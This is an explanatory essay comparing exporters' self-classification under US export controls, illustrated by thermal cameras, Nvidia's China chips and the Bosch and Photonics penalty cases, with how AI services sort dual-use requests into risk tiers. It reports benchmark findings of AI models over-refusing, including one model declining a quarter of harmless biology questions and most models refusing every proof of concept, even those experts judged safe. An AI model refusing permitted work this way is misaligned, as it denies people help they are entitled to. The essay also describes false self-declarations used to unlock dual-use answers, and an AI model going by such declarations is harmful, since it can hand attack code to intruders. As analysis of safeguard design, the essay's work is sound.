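# Relying on the requester or the model to classify how risky a task is

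## How exporters and AI services sort things by risk

In self-classification, the party that wants to do something also decides how risky it is. A set of rules defines risk tiers, which determine the safeguards that apply. The party assigns its own item or request to a tier, and this assignment is called the label. No official approves the label beforehand.

Most of the US export control system relies on exporters to classify their own products. A company that wants to sell a machine tool or a sensor abroad works out for itself how tightly the law controls the product, and usually ships it without asking anyone. Services built on AI models do something similar. They receive requests that range from harmless to catastrophic, including many dual-use requests, which can serve both legitimate and harmful purposes. The safeguards that apply to a request often depend on what the user says about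 it or how a model assesses it.

### One camera, four questions

Thermal cameras, which form pictures from heat, help firefighters find people in smoke and soldiers find people at night. Before an American manufacturer ships one abroad, it must determine whose rules apply, which entry in those rules covers the camera, where the camera is going, and who will use it for what.

Exporters first determine which agency has jurisdiction over a product. The State Department administers the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover the defence items on the US Munitions List. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the looser Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover dual-use goods and some less sensitive military ones. BIS's *Supplement No. 4 to Part 774* sets out the official order of review, which starts with the Munitions List because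 a product on that list falls under the ITAR and its exporter doesn't need to check the Commerce Department's list.

The Munitions List, published in the eCFR (the government's online edition of its regulations), has a category for imaging equipment. Some entries depend on measured performance, such as the one for mobile surveillance systems that can recognise a tank-sized target in real time from more than 3 km away. Others depend on purpose, such as the one for infrared goggles "specially designed for a military end user". A test can show whether a system meets the distance threshold, but judging purpose requires knowing the history of a design, which the maker knows better than any official does.

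If the camera is an ordinary commercial model that is not on the Munitions List, the exporter next checks the Commerce Control List, which has ten categories of goods, each with five product groups. Every entry has an Export Control Classification Number, or ECCN. Entries for military and space items that used to fall under the ITAR take precedence, so the exporter checks those first. A product under the EAR that matches no entry is labelled EAR99 and can usually be exported without a licence.

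A single number in a product's specification can determine its export tier. FLIR, a manufacturer of thermal cameras, offers its PathFindIR series at 30 frames a second or at 9. FLIR's export fact sheet lists the faster version under ECCN 6A003.b.4.b and the slower one under 6A993, which carries lighter controls. The Department of Energy notes in a guide to the camera rules that many manufacturers sell a given model in both speeds. Software can also change a camera's frame rate. A 2009 rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security imposed a licence requirement on software used to increase frame rates, presumably because a buyer could otherwise turn a slow camera into a fast one after delivery.

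Whether a camera needs a licence also depends on its destination. According to the eCFR, each entry on the control list gives reasons for control, such as national security or regional stability, and ties each reason to a column in a chart of countries. Under the Energy Department's guide, whose country list is now dated, the slow camera could go without a licence to any country except six that the US government then classed as supporters of terrorism. For the fast one, FLIR warns that exporters may need government authorisation for every destination except Canada. The 2009 rule relaxed this requirement for certain cameras and 36 destinations, provided the cameras were not going to be built into military goods or embedded in a civil product. Exporters had to report those sales twice a year.

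Even the 9-frame version can need a licence, depending on the customer and the use. Under a separate rule, the eCFR's *§ 744.9 Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) of certain cameras*, an exporter needs one if it "knows or is informed" that a military end user outside a group of allied countries will use the camera. The definition of a military end user includes national police forces and intelligence agencies. Until February 2024, when the Bureau of Industry and Security relaxed the rule, most sales to the armies of those allies needed a licence too.

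BIS also keeps the Entity List of foreign parties that generally cannot receive anything under the EAR, including EAR99 goods, without a licence. At the end of fiscal 2023 it had more than 2,650 entries in 92 countries. Checking a name against the list is clerical work, but determining whether the exporter "knows" who will end up with the camera is harder, because sellers get much of their information about buyers from the buyers themselves.

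### Where an official comes in

The exporter can decide all four points for this camera alone. The law requires the government's involvement before the export only if the answers mean that a licence is needed, or if BIS has already warned the exporter about a particular customer.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.6 Assistance available from BIS for determining licensing and other requirements* lets an exporter who is unsure ask BIS for a classification, or for an advisory opinion on whether a licence is necessary. The exporter may also ask the State Department for a commodity jurisdiction determination, which settles whether the item falls under the ITAR. These requests are optional, except that makers of certain encryption products must submit a classification request before they can use some of the easier export routes.

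Even an official classification starts with one the exporter proposes. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) requires applicants to recommend an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN) and justify it using the item's technical parameters. Applicants also supply the specifications and brochures in the file. The ECCN that BIS provides does not settle jurisdiction, and nobody may cite it as proof that the government considers the item subject to the Export Administration Regulations.

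The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 750.2 Processing of Classification Requests and Advisory Opinions* sets a limit of 14 calendar days for a classification, but the average in fiscal 2023 was 201 days, according to the agency's *Annual Report to Congress, Fiscal Year 2023*. That wait gives a company with an order to fill a reason to trust its own reading. The company can try the agency's *CCL Order of Review Decision Tool*, a web questionnaire that goes through the same steps, but its result is not guaranteed to be correct.

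### How much of the trade the government sees

In fiscal 2023, American companies exported $8.5 billion of goods under BIS licences, or 0.4% of all US exports. Another 0.9% went out under licence exceptions, which waive the licence when a sale meets set conditions. The remaining exports, nearly 99% by value, used neither. Some of these fell under other agencies' rules, such as the ITAR, but for most, the exporter's own conclusion that it needed no licence was the only advance decision.

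The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) processed about 30,500 licence applications in calendar 2025, taking 62 days on average, and answered 35,516 phone and email inquiries from exporters in fiscal 2025, according to its *Annual Report to Congress, Fiscal Year 2025*. BIS calls this pace expeditious and notes that the 2024 average was 60 days. In a July 2026 letter, the Senate Banking Committee (2026) compared the 62-day average with 38 days in 2023 and treated it as a breakdown.

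BIS closed 3,700 classification requests in fiscal 2023, a third fewer than in 2013, according to *Export Controls* (2025), a report from the Government Accountability Office. Of the 2023 requests, 1,100 were for encryption. In the same year BIS completed 3,411 licensing determinations for its own investigators, the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security. In a licensing determination, a BIS officer works out the correct classification of an item in a suspected violation and whether the shipment needed a licence. Excluding encryption, where the rules compel some requests, BIS completed more determinations for investigators than requests from exporters. The comparison is rough, because one request can cover up to six items. Still, it suggests that officials are at least as likely to check an exporter's classification after a suspected violation as before one.

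Few people do this reading. GAO counted 585 funded positions at BIS in fiscal 2024, 52 of them vacant. The unit that handles licences and classifications had 218, one more than in 2013, although licence applications had risen by 53% over roughly the same period. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Fiscal Year 2026 President's Budget Request* (2025), only 33 technical staff made licensing determinations for about 150 criminal investigators. The head of BIS told Congress in July 2026 that enforcement resources were "spread too thin". Kessler (2026), in *FY27 BIS Budget*, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that the enforcement unit had 299 positions and needed 669. An agency asking for money has good reason to stress its shortages, but GAO's staffing figures also indicate that BIS is short of staff.

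### One security request, four sources of a label

A user might ask an AI model for a working program that exploits a known flaw in a company's remote-access gateway, and say that the company has hired her to test its defences. Penetration testers, who break into systems at the owner's invitation, write such programs as part of their work, and intruders use the same ones. The service can answer in full, explain the flaw and its repair without supplying attack code, pass the request to a model with tighter limits, or refuse. Developers write tiers to guide that choice. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, divides security requests into categories, for example. But someone or something still has to decide which tier this request belongs in.

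The easiest information about risk to obtain is the user's own declaration. This may be a sentence in the prompt, a ticked box, or standing instructions in which a business that has built a product on the model describes all its customers as security professionals. Making a declaration takes almost no effort, and a false one can look exactly like a true one. The requester can also be an AI agent. When an agent hands part of a job to a second model, it describes that part in its own words, and the second model judges the risk from that description.

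Evidence of the user's identity carries more weight. A service may check an identity document or an employer, and trusted access programmes loosen safeguards for people who pass. But the risk also depends on the job, which these checks don't assess. A certified tester can still use the program on a network she isn't authorised to test.

The model that answers also judges the risk, using the request, the conversation so far and any attached files to infer what the user is after and how much harm the answer could do. Often this judgement isn't written down and shows only in whether the model helps. In an ordinary chat, the model can't call the client or read the contract to confirm that a test is authorised. It therefore relies heavily on the user's declaration, which makes its judgement less independent of that declaration than it looks.

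A safety classifier is a separate automated system that checks the request, the answer or both, and can block or reroute them. Its developers can tune it to react to the subject alone, so that working exploit code triggers it no matter who asks or what reason they give. This makes it harder to fool with a false explanation, but it also blocks honest security testers as well as attackers, unless the service exempts verified users.

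In this case the four sources could easily conflict. The user says the test is authorised. The service has only her email address and a payment card. The model rates her account as plausible because she has given a scope and a date, but the classifier flags the code. The outcome depends on which source the service ranks highest. Export rules settle part of the ranking in advance, since a listed customer outweighs a harmless product, but the designer of an AI service has to choose one.

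### Wrong labels

Under-labelling gives something a lower tier than the rules require, as when an exporter ships a 30-frame camera as a 9-frame one or an AI service treats an attack on a live network as a classroom exercise. Over-labelling gives it a higher tier than the rules require. An exporter that files its slow camera under the fast camera's entry may wait two months for a licence it never needed. An AI service that mistakes the hired tester for an intruder leaves her client with a security flaw.

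Over-labelling and under-labelling harm different people. An exporter that over-labels its own product loses time or the sale, so it has a strong reason to find the mistake. If an AI service over-labels a request, the user is the one affected and can at least complain. Under-labelling saves the exporter or the user trouble, and nobody in the transaction is likely to object because the harm falls on somebody else, perhaps years later and in another country.

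A wrong label can also be either a mistake or a lie, and the paperwork is identical in both cases. One clerk may look up the camera's name and miss that it comes in two speeds, while another knows the speed and deliberately types the number for the other version. Similarly, a tester who sincerely believes that her client owns the network, when a hosting company does, may write the same prompt as a tester who is lying. Clearer rules help the careless clerk, but they may also help the dishonest one by showing exactly which number to type.

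Anyone who designs or judges such a scheme faces the question of what happens when the party that gains from a low tier also supplies the label or the facts behind it. The problem is plainer when that party supplies the label, as exporters routinely do when they write their own ECCN on a form. It is easier to overlook when the party supplies only the facts, because somebody else appears to be deciding. BIS engineers classify a camera from the applicant's specifications, and a model judges a request from the user's description of it. The model's developer also has a stake in the outcome, since it trained the model to be helpful and earns money when people find it so.

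## Writing tiers that people and models can apply

A risk tier needs a factual criterion for deciding which items belong in it. Export rules use measurable properties, purposes and histories, and AI services have begun to define tiers with the same kinds of criteria. The choice of criterion determines who can assign a label and whether anyone else can check it.

### Measurements, purposes and histories

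The Commerce Control List classifies many lasers by the wavelength, duration and energy of their pulses. An engineer with the right instruments can measure all three, and a second engineer should get the same figures. The same applies to the frame rate of a thermal camera. The labeller needs the specification and an exact definition of the quantity, but doesn't need to know about the customer or the designer's intentions.

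Purpose is harder to see. The phrase "specially designed", which puts some infrared goggles on the Munitions List, also appears throughout the Commerce Department's list, and the regulations try to replace judgement with a procedure. The definition first covers any item whose development gave it the properties that an entry controls, along with parts for use in a listed product. It then excludes some of them, such as ordinary fasteners, or a part equivalent to one already used in an uncontrolled product. A company can also have a part excluded by proving, with documents from the time of development, that it developed the part for both controlled and uncontrolled products. Classification can therefore depend on old records, which the maker may still have but a distributor probably never had.

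Some labels depend on an item's history, which testing the item can't reveal. The foreign direct product rule brings certain foreign-made goods under US rules because of the American technology or equipment used to make them. Two chips with the same circuit and speed can carry different labels because their factories bought different machines. The seller has to ask its supplier, who may have to ask someone else. AI requests also have histories that their text doesn't show. A question about one step of a chemical process reads the same whatever the user asked in another conversation an hour earlier.

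### Chips built to miss the line

Measurable thresholds have their own weakness, because manufacturers can see exactly where they are. In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security restricted exports to China of chips that reached two thresholds. The first was a processing performance score of 4,800, calculated by multiplying trillions of operations per second by the length in bits of the numbers involved. The second was a speed of 600 gigabytes a second for exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia's A100, then a standard chip for AI work, reached both. It performed 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives a score of 4,992, and its links carried 600 gigabytes a second.

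Within weeks Nvidia had a version for Chinese customers, the A800, with the same computing performance but slower links, at 400 gigabytes a second. In 2023 it released the H800, a version of the newer H100 with link speed cut from 900 gigabytes a second to 400. A chip had to meet both thresholds to be controlled, so lowering one was enough to put these chips outside the tier, and classifying them as uncontrolled was correct. Link speed matters when thousands of chips train one model together, but engineers can organise the work to depend less on it. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, reported in December 2024 that it had trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

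The Bureau responded in October 2023 by dropping link speed from the test. Under the new rule, a performance score of 4,800 was enough by itself to put a data-centre chip in the strictest tier, which caught both the A800 and the H800. A score of 1,600 was also enough if the chip had at least 5.92 points per square millimetre. This density test stops buyers from combining many small chips to get the same performance. The rule also exempted chips scoring under 4,800 if their makers neither designed nor marketed them for data centres, so the classification again depended partly on a chip's purpose.

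A looser band of controls began at 2,400 for chips of moderate density. Nvidia's next product for China, the H20, scored 2,368. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that the H20 also needed a licence.

A rule can still work when manufacturers design products to stay below its threshold. FLIR's 9-frame-per-second camera sits in a lower tier because a slow picture is less useful to a soldier, and regulators presumably want manufacturers to offer it. The A800 was different because it kept nearly all of the capability that had worried officials.

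Illegal drug makers similarly alter a controlled compound until it no longer matches the list. In *ChemGuard-MS*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether screening software would have caught such compounds before governments listed them. They let the software compare each newly controlled substance only with substances controlled before it. Screening by structural similarity and physical properties missed compounds whose core structure was new to the lists.

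Their own system combines evidence about the molecule with the action the user requests, which a small language model classifies as describing, protecting, transforming or acquiring. It allows a question about a poison's hazards but not a request to make the poison. In a test on 492 compounds, the system blocked 93.9% of requests to make or obtain compounds from the risk lists and held the rest for human review. It let through 98.3% of descriptive and protective requests. It did less well on ordinary chemistry, blocking or holding 25.1% of requests to make or obtain harmless reference compounds. The researchers built the requests from templates, and real users will word theirs less tidily. Still, the design replaces one vague question (is this request dangerous?) with two narrower ones that a labeller can answer separately.

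### Four categories for security requests

Anthropic also sorts security requests mainly by the action. It trained safety classifiers for Claude Fable 5, a model it made available worldwide in mid-2026, to distinguish four categories.

| Category | Examples | Intended response |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, writing or debugging malware | Block |
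| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, exploit development, finding flaws that other widely available models can't easily find | Block until Anthropic has better ways to limit access to known good actors |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find, testing encryption protocols for research | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a precaution |
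| Benign use | Secure coding, installing patches, log analysis, reverse engineering of malware | Allow, apart from some false alarms |

Anthropic accepts that defenders regularly practise some of the techniques in the prohibited category, such as evading detection software, but prohibits them because they are far more useful to attackers than to defenders. The company can make that judgement once, in advance, for a whole class of actions, so the classifier only has to recognise the class.

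A prohibited task can be hard to recognise. For example, taking malware apart to see how it works is benign but debugging it is prohibited, and both tasks may start from the same file.

For high-risk dual use, Anthropic says that honest work differs from an attack in who is doing it and under what authorisation. Neither is visible in the request. Anthropic chose to over-label the whole category, and disclosed this, rather than let the classifier guess from what a penetration tester says about herself.

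Software flaws are hard to classify for a different reason. Finding a flaw counts as high-risk if other widely available models can't easily find it, and low-risk otherwise. But when a user submits code and asks what is wrong with it, nobody yet knows how hard the flaw will be to find. The threshold also rises whenever a competitor releases a better model, so the right label for the same request may change within months.

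Some requests in the low-risk category are blocked despite its mild name. The category overlaps with what Anthropic calls the safety margin, the probably harmless requests that its classifiers block so that fewer dangerous ones get through. Anthropic made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. Judging a scheme like this requires looking at both how the service describes each tier and how it handles requests in that tier.

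### Three sets for biology questions

In *BioTIER*, Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) divide biological information into sets by the harm it could do and specify who may receive each set. The researchers, most of them at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, call the narrowest set Catastrophe Avoidance. It includes how to obtain live high-risk pathogens or get around the screening of DNA orders, and they want models to refuse it to everyone except people who test the safeguards. A set of dual-use biomedical research, including general methods of virus engineering, would be open to verified scientists whose institutions oversee them. Models should never refuse the remaining set, Related Biology. It deliberately includes harmless questions about alarming subjects, because otherwise a model that reacts to the word "bioweapon" would look more discerning than it is.

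Fifteen specialists with doctorates wrote 542 test questions: 249 for Catastrophe Avoidance, 149 for dual-use research and 144 for Related Biology. Each question went through three rounds of review and needed the reviewers' consensus. The team asked each of 52 models every question ten times. A refusal counted as correct on the two restricted sets, since ordinary users shouldn't receive answers to those questions.

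Correct refusal rates ranged from 5.6% for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 96.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Most models answered more than 98% of the harmless questions, but Sonnet 4.6 answered only 76.3%, and its mistaken refusals were concentrated among the harmless questions closest to the boundary. Most models answered every question in one Catastrophe Avoidance theme, which Marshall and colleagues don't name for safety reasons. Only 10 of the 398 restricted questions drew consistent refusals from all 52 models.

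The results also changed quickly. When the team repeated the test on four leading models in July 2026, within weeks of the first run, the rate of correct refusals had risen from 45.5% to 73.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but had fallen from 67.2% to 52.3% for GPT-5.5 and from 80.2% to 68.0% for Grok 4.20. Only Claude Opus 4.8's rate stayed the same. The questions and the marking were identical, so the services were applying the same tiers differently.

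These scores show which models refuse what the experts wanted refused. The proposed access scheme would depend on whether a model can tell a catastrophic question from a merely dual-use one, which the scores can't show because the headline figure pools the two and the test included no verified scientists. The consensus rule produces dependable examples, but it removes the questions on which qualified people would have kept disagreeing, and Marshall and colleagues acknowledge that edge cases may still remain.

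### How far experts agree

There is some evidence that this disagreement can be large, even among experts. *Mapping variation in dual use risk assessments of synthetic biology projects* (Greene, Alexanian and Palmer, 2025) describes a 2021 study in which 18 experienced reviewers of dual-use research assessed four real projects from iGEM, an international student competition in synthetic biology. One team had proposed using insects to spread a protective virus among crops, and another had engineered bacteria to produce psilocybin. Between 8 and 11 reviewers assessed each project, using a form adapted from US government guidance. They rated overall risk from 1 to 5, and for two of the projects their ratings covered four of the five points.

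The experts also considered eight possible precautions, from extra training to stopping the project. Two experts picked at random agreed on about 60% of these, little better than chance. The experts endorsed 2.43 of the eight precautions on average, and two people choosing at random at that rate would agree about 58% of the time. Two of the eight experts who judged the insect project thought it should stop. The 49 students whom Greene and colleagues surveyed for comparison varied no more in their risk ratings than the experts did.

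Real review committees probably do better. The reviewers in this study worked alone and couldn't question the project teams, and the researchers had picked projects that were neither plainly safe nor plainly dangerous. But tiers are most useful for borderline projects like these.

A narrower question seems to help. In *CyberDualEval*, Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues (2026) asked three security experts how much work would remain between a minimal correct answer and a real attack, rather than how dangerous the request was. The requests were for proofs of concept, which demonstrate that a software flaw exists. At level 1 of their scale, the proof of concept shows only that an attacker could reach the flaw. Level 2 gives a limited effect, level 3 a powerful and reusable capability, and level 4 a working attack or something trivially close to one.

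Even with detailed written guidance, two experts gave the same level in only 52.5% of comparisons. The most important decision is whether a request belongs in the lower two levels, which the study treats as safe, or the upper two. Experts agreed on that 82.4% of the time, against roughly 54% by chance, so more than one pair in six would disagree about whether the user should get an answer. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.615. Klaus Krippendorff, who devised it, suggested 0.667 as the minimum for even tentative conclusions.

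Experts can also agree and be wrong, so Saebo and colleagues tested the scale experimentally. They gave two AI models finished proofs of concept and measured whether these helped the models produce working attacks. One model succeeded on 26 of 27 tasks with a level 4 proof of concept, compared with 15 without it. At level 3 the gain was smaller, from 14 to 17 out of 24. The second model also improved at both levels. Few tiering schemes have been tested this way, and the results are stronger evidence for the line between levels 2 and 3 than the experts' votes.

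People seem to agree more about what they can observe than about what somebody meant. In the annotation exercise for *Recoverability-Controlled Safety Miscalibration in Large Language Models* (2026), pairs of annotators judging whether a model had refused reached a kappa, another chance-corrected measure, of 0.74 to 0.82. For a structured score of intent, kappa was only 0.08 to 0.25. Part of that gap must come from the format, since the refusal question was yes-or-no and the intent score had five fields. Even so, the low agreement on intent suggests that people may struggle to apply any tier that depends on "malicious intent" consistently.

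The ten models that Saebo and colleagues tested mostly did not make the finer distinction. The benchmark adds the share of safe requests a model answers to the share of risky ones it refuses, then subtracts 1. A model that treats every request alike scores 0, and one that sorts them perfectly scores 1. A crude rule that answers every request to analyse code and refuses every proof of concept and exploit would score 0.733. No model beat that, and the best, GPT-6 Astra, reached 0.724 by behaving almost exactly like the crude rule. Five of the seven closed models refused every proof of concept, including the 157 that the experts had placed on the safe side. Claude Opus 4.8 refused more of the lower-risk proofs of concept (93.0%) than of the higher-risk ones (75.8%).

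### When AI companies classify their own products

The European Union's AI Act, like export controls, allows some self-classification. An annex lists uses of AI, in areas such as hiring, education and policing, that normally make a system high-risk and bring many obligations. Under Article 6(3), the provider, usually the company that developed the system, may conclude that its own product is not high-risk because it poses no significant risk of harm. For example, the product may perform a narrow procedural task or only do preparatory work for a human assessment. This exemption doesn't apply to systems that profile people.

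Those conditions describe purposes, which are hard for a provider to determine. Software that summarises benefit applications for a caseworker is nominally preparatory. But if the caseworker reads only the summary, the software comes close to making the decision, and its provider may never find out.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to exempt providers who use Article 6(3) from registering their systems in the EU's database. The final text, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), kept the registration requirement but shortened the form. Providers must also write down their assessment before the system goes on the market, and national authorities can demand to see it. This creates more of a record than most export decisions do, since an American exporter who concludes that it needs no licence enters nothing in a public register.

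The amendments to the EU AI Act moved the deadlines for high-risk obligations to 2027 and 2028, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Another law firm, Paul Weiss, noted that the Commission's guidelines on how to classify a system were still in draft when the amendments appeared in July 2026.

The same regulation fixed a criterion that had caused trouble elsewhere in the Act. An AI system can be high-risk because it is a "safety component" of a product such as a machine. The new definition covers components intended to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, and the provider determines what a component is intended for. It also covers any component whose failure would endanger people or property, whatever its intended purpose, so a provider can't keep such a component out of the tier by describing its purpose differently. Other designers could adopt the same rule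 and count the consequences of failure regardless of the stated purpose.

No published study seems to measure how often two providers would reach the same answer under Article 6(3). In the closest work, *Self-Service or Not?*, Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2026) built a web questionnaire from the Act's rules, including that article, and had 78 employees of a large industrial company try it. The researchers watched participants use it in a first round with 11 people. Some gave wrong answers about the list of prohibited practices because they considered how somebody might misuse their system, when the question was about its intended use. The meaning of "safety component" also confused people, partly because EU machinery law defines the term differently. Five of the ten people who answered a follow-up survey felt confident classifying a system with the tool.

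The other 67 worked unobserved, and 21 of them reported difficulty with particular questions. Nine had trouble with whether other EU product laws required an outside assessment of their system, which can require knowing the scope of 20 separate laws. Each participant classified their own system, so Schnitzer and colleagues could record confusion but not whether two people would give the same system the same label.

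*Good Intentions, Risky Inventions* (2024) reports a more encouraging result. A language model sorted 138 uses of mobile and wearable AI into the Act's risk classes, and two of the paper's authors reached the same class as the model in 85% of cases. This result deserves less weight because the model had generated the uses itself, as brief descriptions in a standard format. Real products have more features and less clearly defined purposes.

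### Two tests for a usable tier

A designer can easily test whether two people would apply a tier alike by having them separately label the same batch of real requests, including awkward ones. The designer should report how often they chose the same tier and how often their choices led to the same safeguards, along with the agreement expected by chance for each figure. The designer should also read each disagreement. If the labellers understood a term differently, a definition and a worked example may settle it; the people in the AI Act study opened definitions and examples more than any other kind of help. If they understood the request identically but disagreed about how much risk is tolerable, better wording won't help, and the scheme's owner has to choose the threshold.

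The other test is whether the labeller can see the facts that determine the tier. For each tier, the designer can write down those facts and who knows them when the task is labelled. For example, anyone with a datasheet knows a camera's frame rate, while the tester and her client know whether she has permission. Where the labeller can't see a fact, the designer can require documents, base the tier on something visible such as the requested action, or put the whole class in the higher tier. Documents take time and can be forged, visible substitutes can be gamed, and the higher tier turns honest users away.

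The chip rule of October 2022 would have passed both tests. Any two engineers would have labelled the A800 the same way, and every fact they needed was on its datasheet. The rule failed because a chip could avoid it on link speed alone. Before publishing a threshold, its author should also work out the most capable product someone could sell just below it.

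## Honest mistakes by the party that labels

Exporters can make honest mistakes about whether a sale needs a licence. Robert Bosch, a German engineering group with more than 400,000 employees, seems to have made one at first. Between September 2020 and September 2024 it sold $72.4 million of sensors and software to Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, without the American licences it needed. BIS's *Order Relating to Robert Bosch GmbH*, issued in June 2026, lists 109 violations, 103 of which go back to one mistaken email, and sets a penalty of $36.2 million, half the value of the goods.

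### Two rules for foreign-made goods

Bosch Sensortec, a subsidiary, makes small sensors that detect motion, pressure and direction in phones and cars. It made the sensors in this case outside the United States. American export rules can still apply to foreign-made products in two ways, and the person who wrote the email confused them.

Under the 25% content rule, a foreign-made item is not subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) for most destinations if controlled American components make up 25% or less of its value. The Bureau of Industry and Security leaves the calculation to the seller, who divides the value of those components by the value of the finished item.

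The foreign direct product rule depends on what was used to make a product. BIS extended it in August 2020 to cover more sales to Huawei. Since then, a foreign-made item has needed a licence if the seller knows that Huawei is a party to the sale and an essential piece of equipment in the factory is itself the direct product of certain American technology or software. BIS considers equipment essential if the factory uses it at any stage of production, including testing.

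A sensor with no American parts can therefore pass the content rule and still need a licence. BIS's *Supplement No. 2 to Part 734* doesn't count technology used to make a product as part of the product's content. Nine of the eleven sensor models contained parts that Bosch made in Germany on epitaxy machines, which deposit thin crystal layers on silicon. The machines came from another non-American company, but they were the direct product of controlled American technology or software. The other two models contained chips from a contract manufacturer with similar equipment.

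On 25 August 2020, eight days after the new rule took effect, a trade compliance employee in Germany emailed Sensortec's managers. The employee wrote that if their products had less than 25% American content, and that content didn't fall under certain ECCNs, "there is no impact, and no licensing requirements apply". The employee had mistakenly added ECCNs from the foreign direct product rule to the content rule's test. Those ECCNs cover software and technology, so the physical parts of a sensor couldn't match one.

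Bosch had procedures for checking where a product was made and how much American content it had, which may be why the employee relied on the content rule. Few people at Bosch could have corrected the email. For most of the period, the American team that advised the whole group on US export controls consisted mainly of two employees, one of whom also worked on customs and tariffs.

Bosch correctly classified the sensors as EAR99, the lowest tier, and BIS agrees. But Bosch was wrong to conclude that they needed no licence. They needed one because of who was buying them and which machines had made them. An inspector who compared the datasheets with the Commerce Control List would have found nothing wrong with any of the 103 sales.

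### Four years of warnings

A week after the email, a supplier that assembled and tested chips for Sensortec wrote to Sensortec's purchasing department. It explained the new rule, advised Sensortec to assume that the rule covered the supplier's equipment, and asked whether any of the products were going to Huawei. Compliance staff in Germany drafted a general and inaccurate reply, which a senior Sensortec manager signed. The supplier wrote back that the reply didn't address the new rule and that its factories did use controlled American equipment. The purchasing staff took no further action. The manager's reply was dated 15 September 2020, and the first sale on BIS's list took place the next day.

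Bosch's American compliance staff nearly caught the error. On 4 September one of them sent the business units a spreadsheet with questions about the machines behind every product they sold to Huawei. The same senior manager answered that Sensortec's products weren't affected. Chips were scarce that year, and the manager added, "I am looking for every minute I can spare the team." Other employees sent back some details about manufacturing and suppliers, but not enough to show whether the products were affected, and nobody in compliance pressed them for more. BIS thinks proper answers would probably have exposed the problem.

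In February 2021, a different compliance employee in Germany got the rule right. The maker of the epitaxy machines had asked a Bosch factory to certify that it wouldn't use them for Huawei or similar customers. The employee advised the factory to sign only if nothing made on the machines went to Huawei. The senior manager then sent the factory the August 2020 email, and the factory signed without trying to reconcile the two pieces of advice.

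Sensortec staff also signed certifications for two contract chip manufacturers between 2021 and 2024, promising not to supply the manufacturers' products to any company with a "footnote 1 designation". They later explained that they hadn't realised Huawei had one. A form that named Huawei would have been harder to sign by mistake. The term comes from a footnote to the Entity List, where BIS first put the Huawei rule. BIS moved the rule into a section with the other foreign direct product rules in February 2022, according to the Federal Register (2022), but the term remained in use.

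By then, BIS had published *General Prohibition No. 3*, a checklist that was online by December 2020, with yes-or-no questions about the technology and plant used to produce a foreign-made item. Working through it might have shown the email's author that the sensors' content wasn't the issue.

In May 2023 a contract management employee at Sensortec came across correct advice that the American team had given another Bosch business and forwarded it to the managing director and the senior manager. The managing director told the senior manager to "make sure that answers here are controlled by you". When the employee asked again, the senior manager arranged to meet in person. BIS found no evidence that anyone at Sensortec pursued the question after that meeting.

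A month later a prospective supplier told Sensortec that it couldn't pass the supplier's chips on to Huawei without authorisation. The supplier cited the rule and a $300 million penalty that BIS had just imposed on Seagate, a disk-drive maker, for its sales to Huawei. A Bosch compliance employee attributed the restriction to the supplier's internal policy. The managing director concluded that the supplier was unsuitable.

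After the rule changed, Bosch also put an internal block on orders from Huawei, so that somebody had to review each one. But compliance staff in Germany relied on the mistaken advice in the August 2020 email when they reviewed the orders, and repeatedly released them.

The other six violations came from ETAS, another subsidiary, which sold Huawei $1.9 million of security software for cars after compliance staff decided that the rule covered only physical goods. The rule also covered this software because ETAS had tested it on controlled equipment. Two misreadings produced all 109 violations, so the number of violations is a poor measure of how often a company misreads the rules.

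### How honest was it?

The Department of Justice (2026) declined to prosecute Bosch. The crime requires wilfulness, and Bosch maintains that its mistakes weren't wilful. Prosecutors didn't endorse that view. They stopped investigating because Bosch had reported itself, cooperated, added 66 compliance employees, faced a large civil penalty and agreed to give up its $11.4 million profit. They remained free to charge individuals. The department's statement on the case, *National Security Division Announces First Declination*, refers to an "alleged scheme" and mentions that Bosch disciplined staff.

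The email looks like a sincere misreading by somebody trying to apply a week-old rule. The later conduct is harder to judge, because an honest mistake can last when people with an interest in it avoid looking at it again. It was ordinary for a manager to rely on compliance advice in September 2020, but by mid-2023 several people had given the same manager reasons to doubt it. When BIS announced the settlement, its enforcement chief, David Peters, said that Bosch had had "several opportunities to avoid these violations" (BIS, 2026).

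The damage is uncertain too. The sensors were for consumer and automotive products, and BIS had a policy of considering case by case some applications to supply Huawei with telecoms goods below the 5G level. BIS might have approved some of these sales, but it never reviewed them because Bosch didn't apply.

### Misclassified lasers and undervalued cameras

Photonics Industries, a laser manufacturer on Long Island, exported 25 lasers to China in December 2014 and tried to send eight more. BIS controlled these lasers, whose pulses last trillionths of a second, for national security reasons. According to BIS's *Charging Letter* (2021), Photonics wrongly labelled them EAR99 and never asked BIS for a classification. Baker Botts' *Product Misclassification Results In Laser Manufacturer Settling With BIS* reports that the company paid $350,000 to settle.

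Photonics had built the lasers, so it was well placed to check their specifications against the control list. BIS seems to have doubted the company's explanation, since it wrote that Photonics had "purportedly mistakenly" classified the lasers. Photonics had also told its shipping agent to declare Hong Kong as the final destination, although it knew the lasers were going to Shenzhen in mainland China. A seller who believed the lasers were EAR99 had no obvious reason to hide their destination, but Photonics said it was following the customer's request, and the customer may have had its own reasons.

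In May 2016, when Photonics already knew that BIS was investigating, it sent another laser to Sichuan University, which had been on the Entity List since 2012. This laser really was EAR99, but it needed a licence because the university was listed, and Photonics had no system for checking customers against the list. BIS brought a similar case against Coastal, a Californian company whose brushes clean silicon wafers. According to Mondaq's *BIS Settles With Semiconductor Equipment Manufacturer That Exported EAR99 Technology*, BIS alleged that Coastal sold $400,088 of brushes and related products to two listed Chinese chipmakers.

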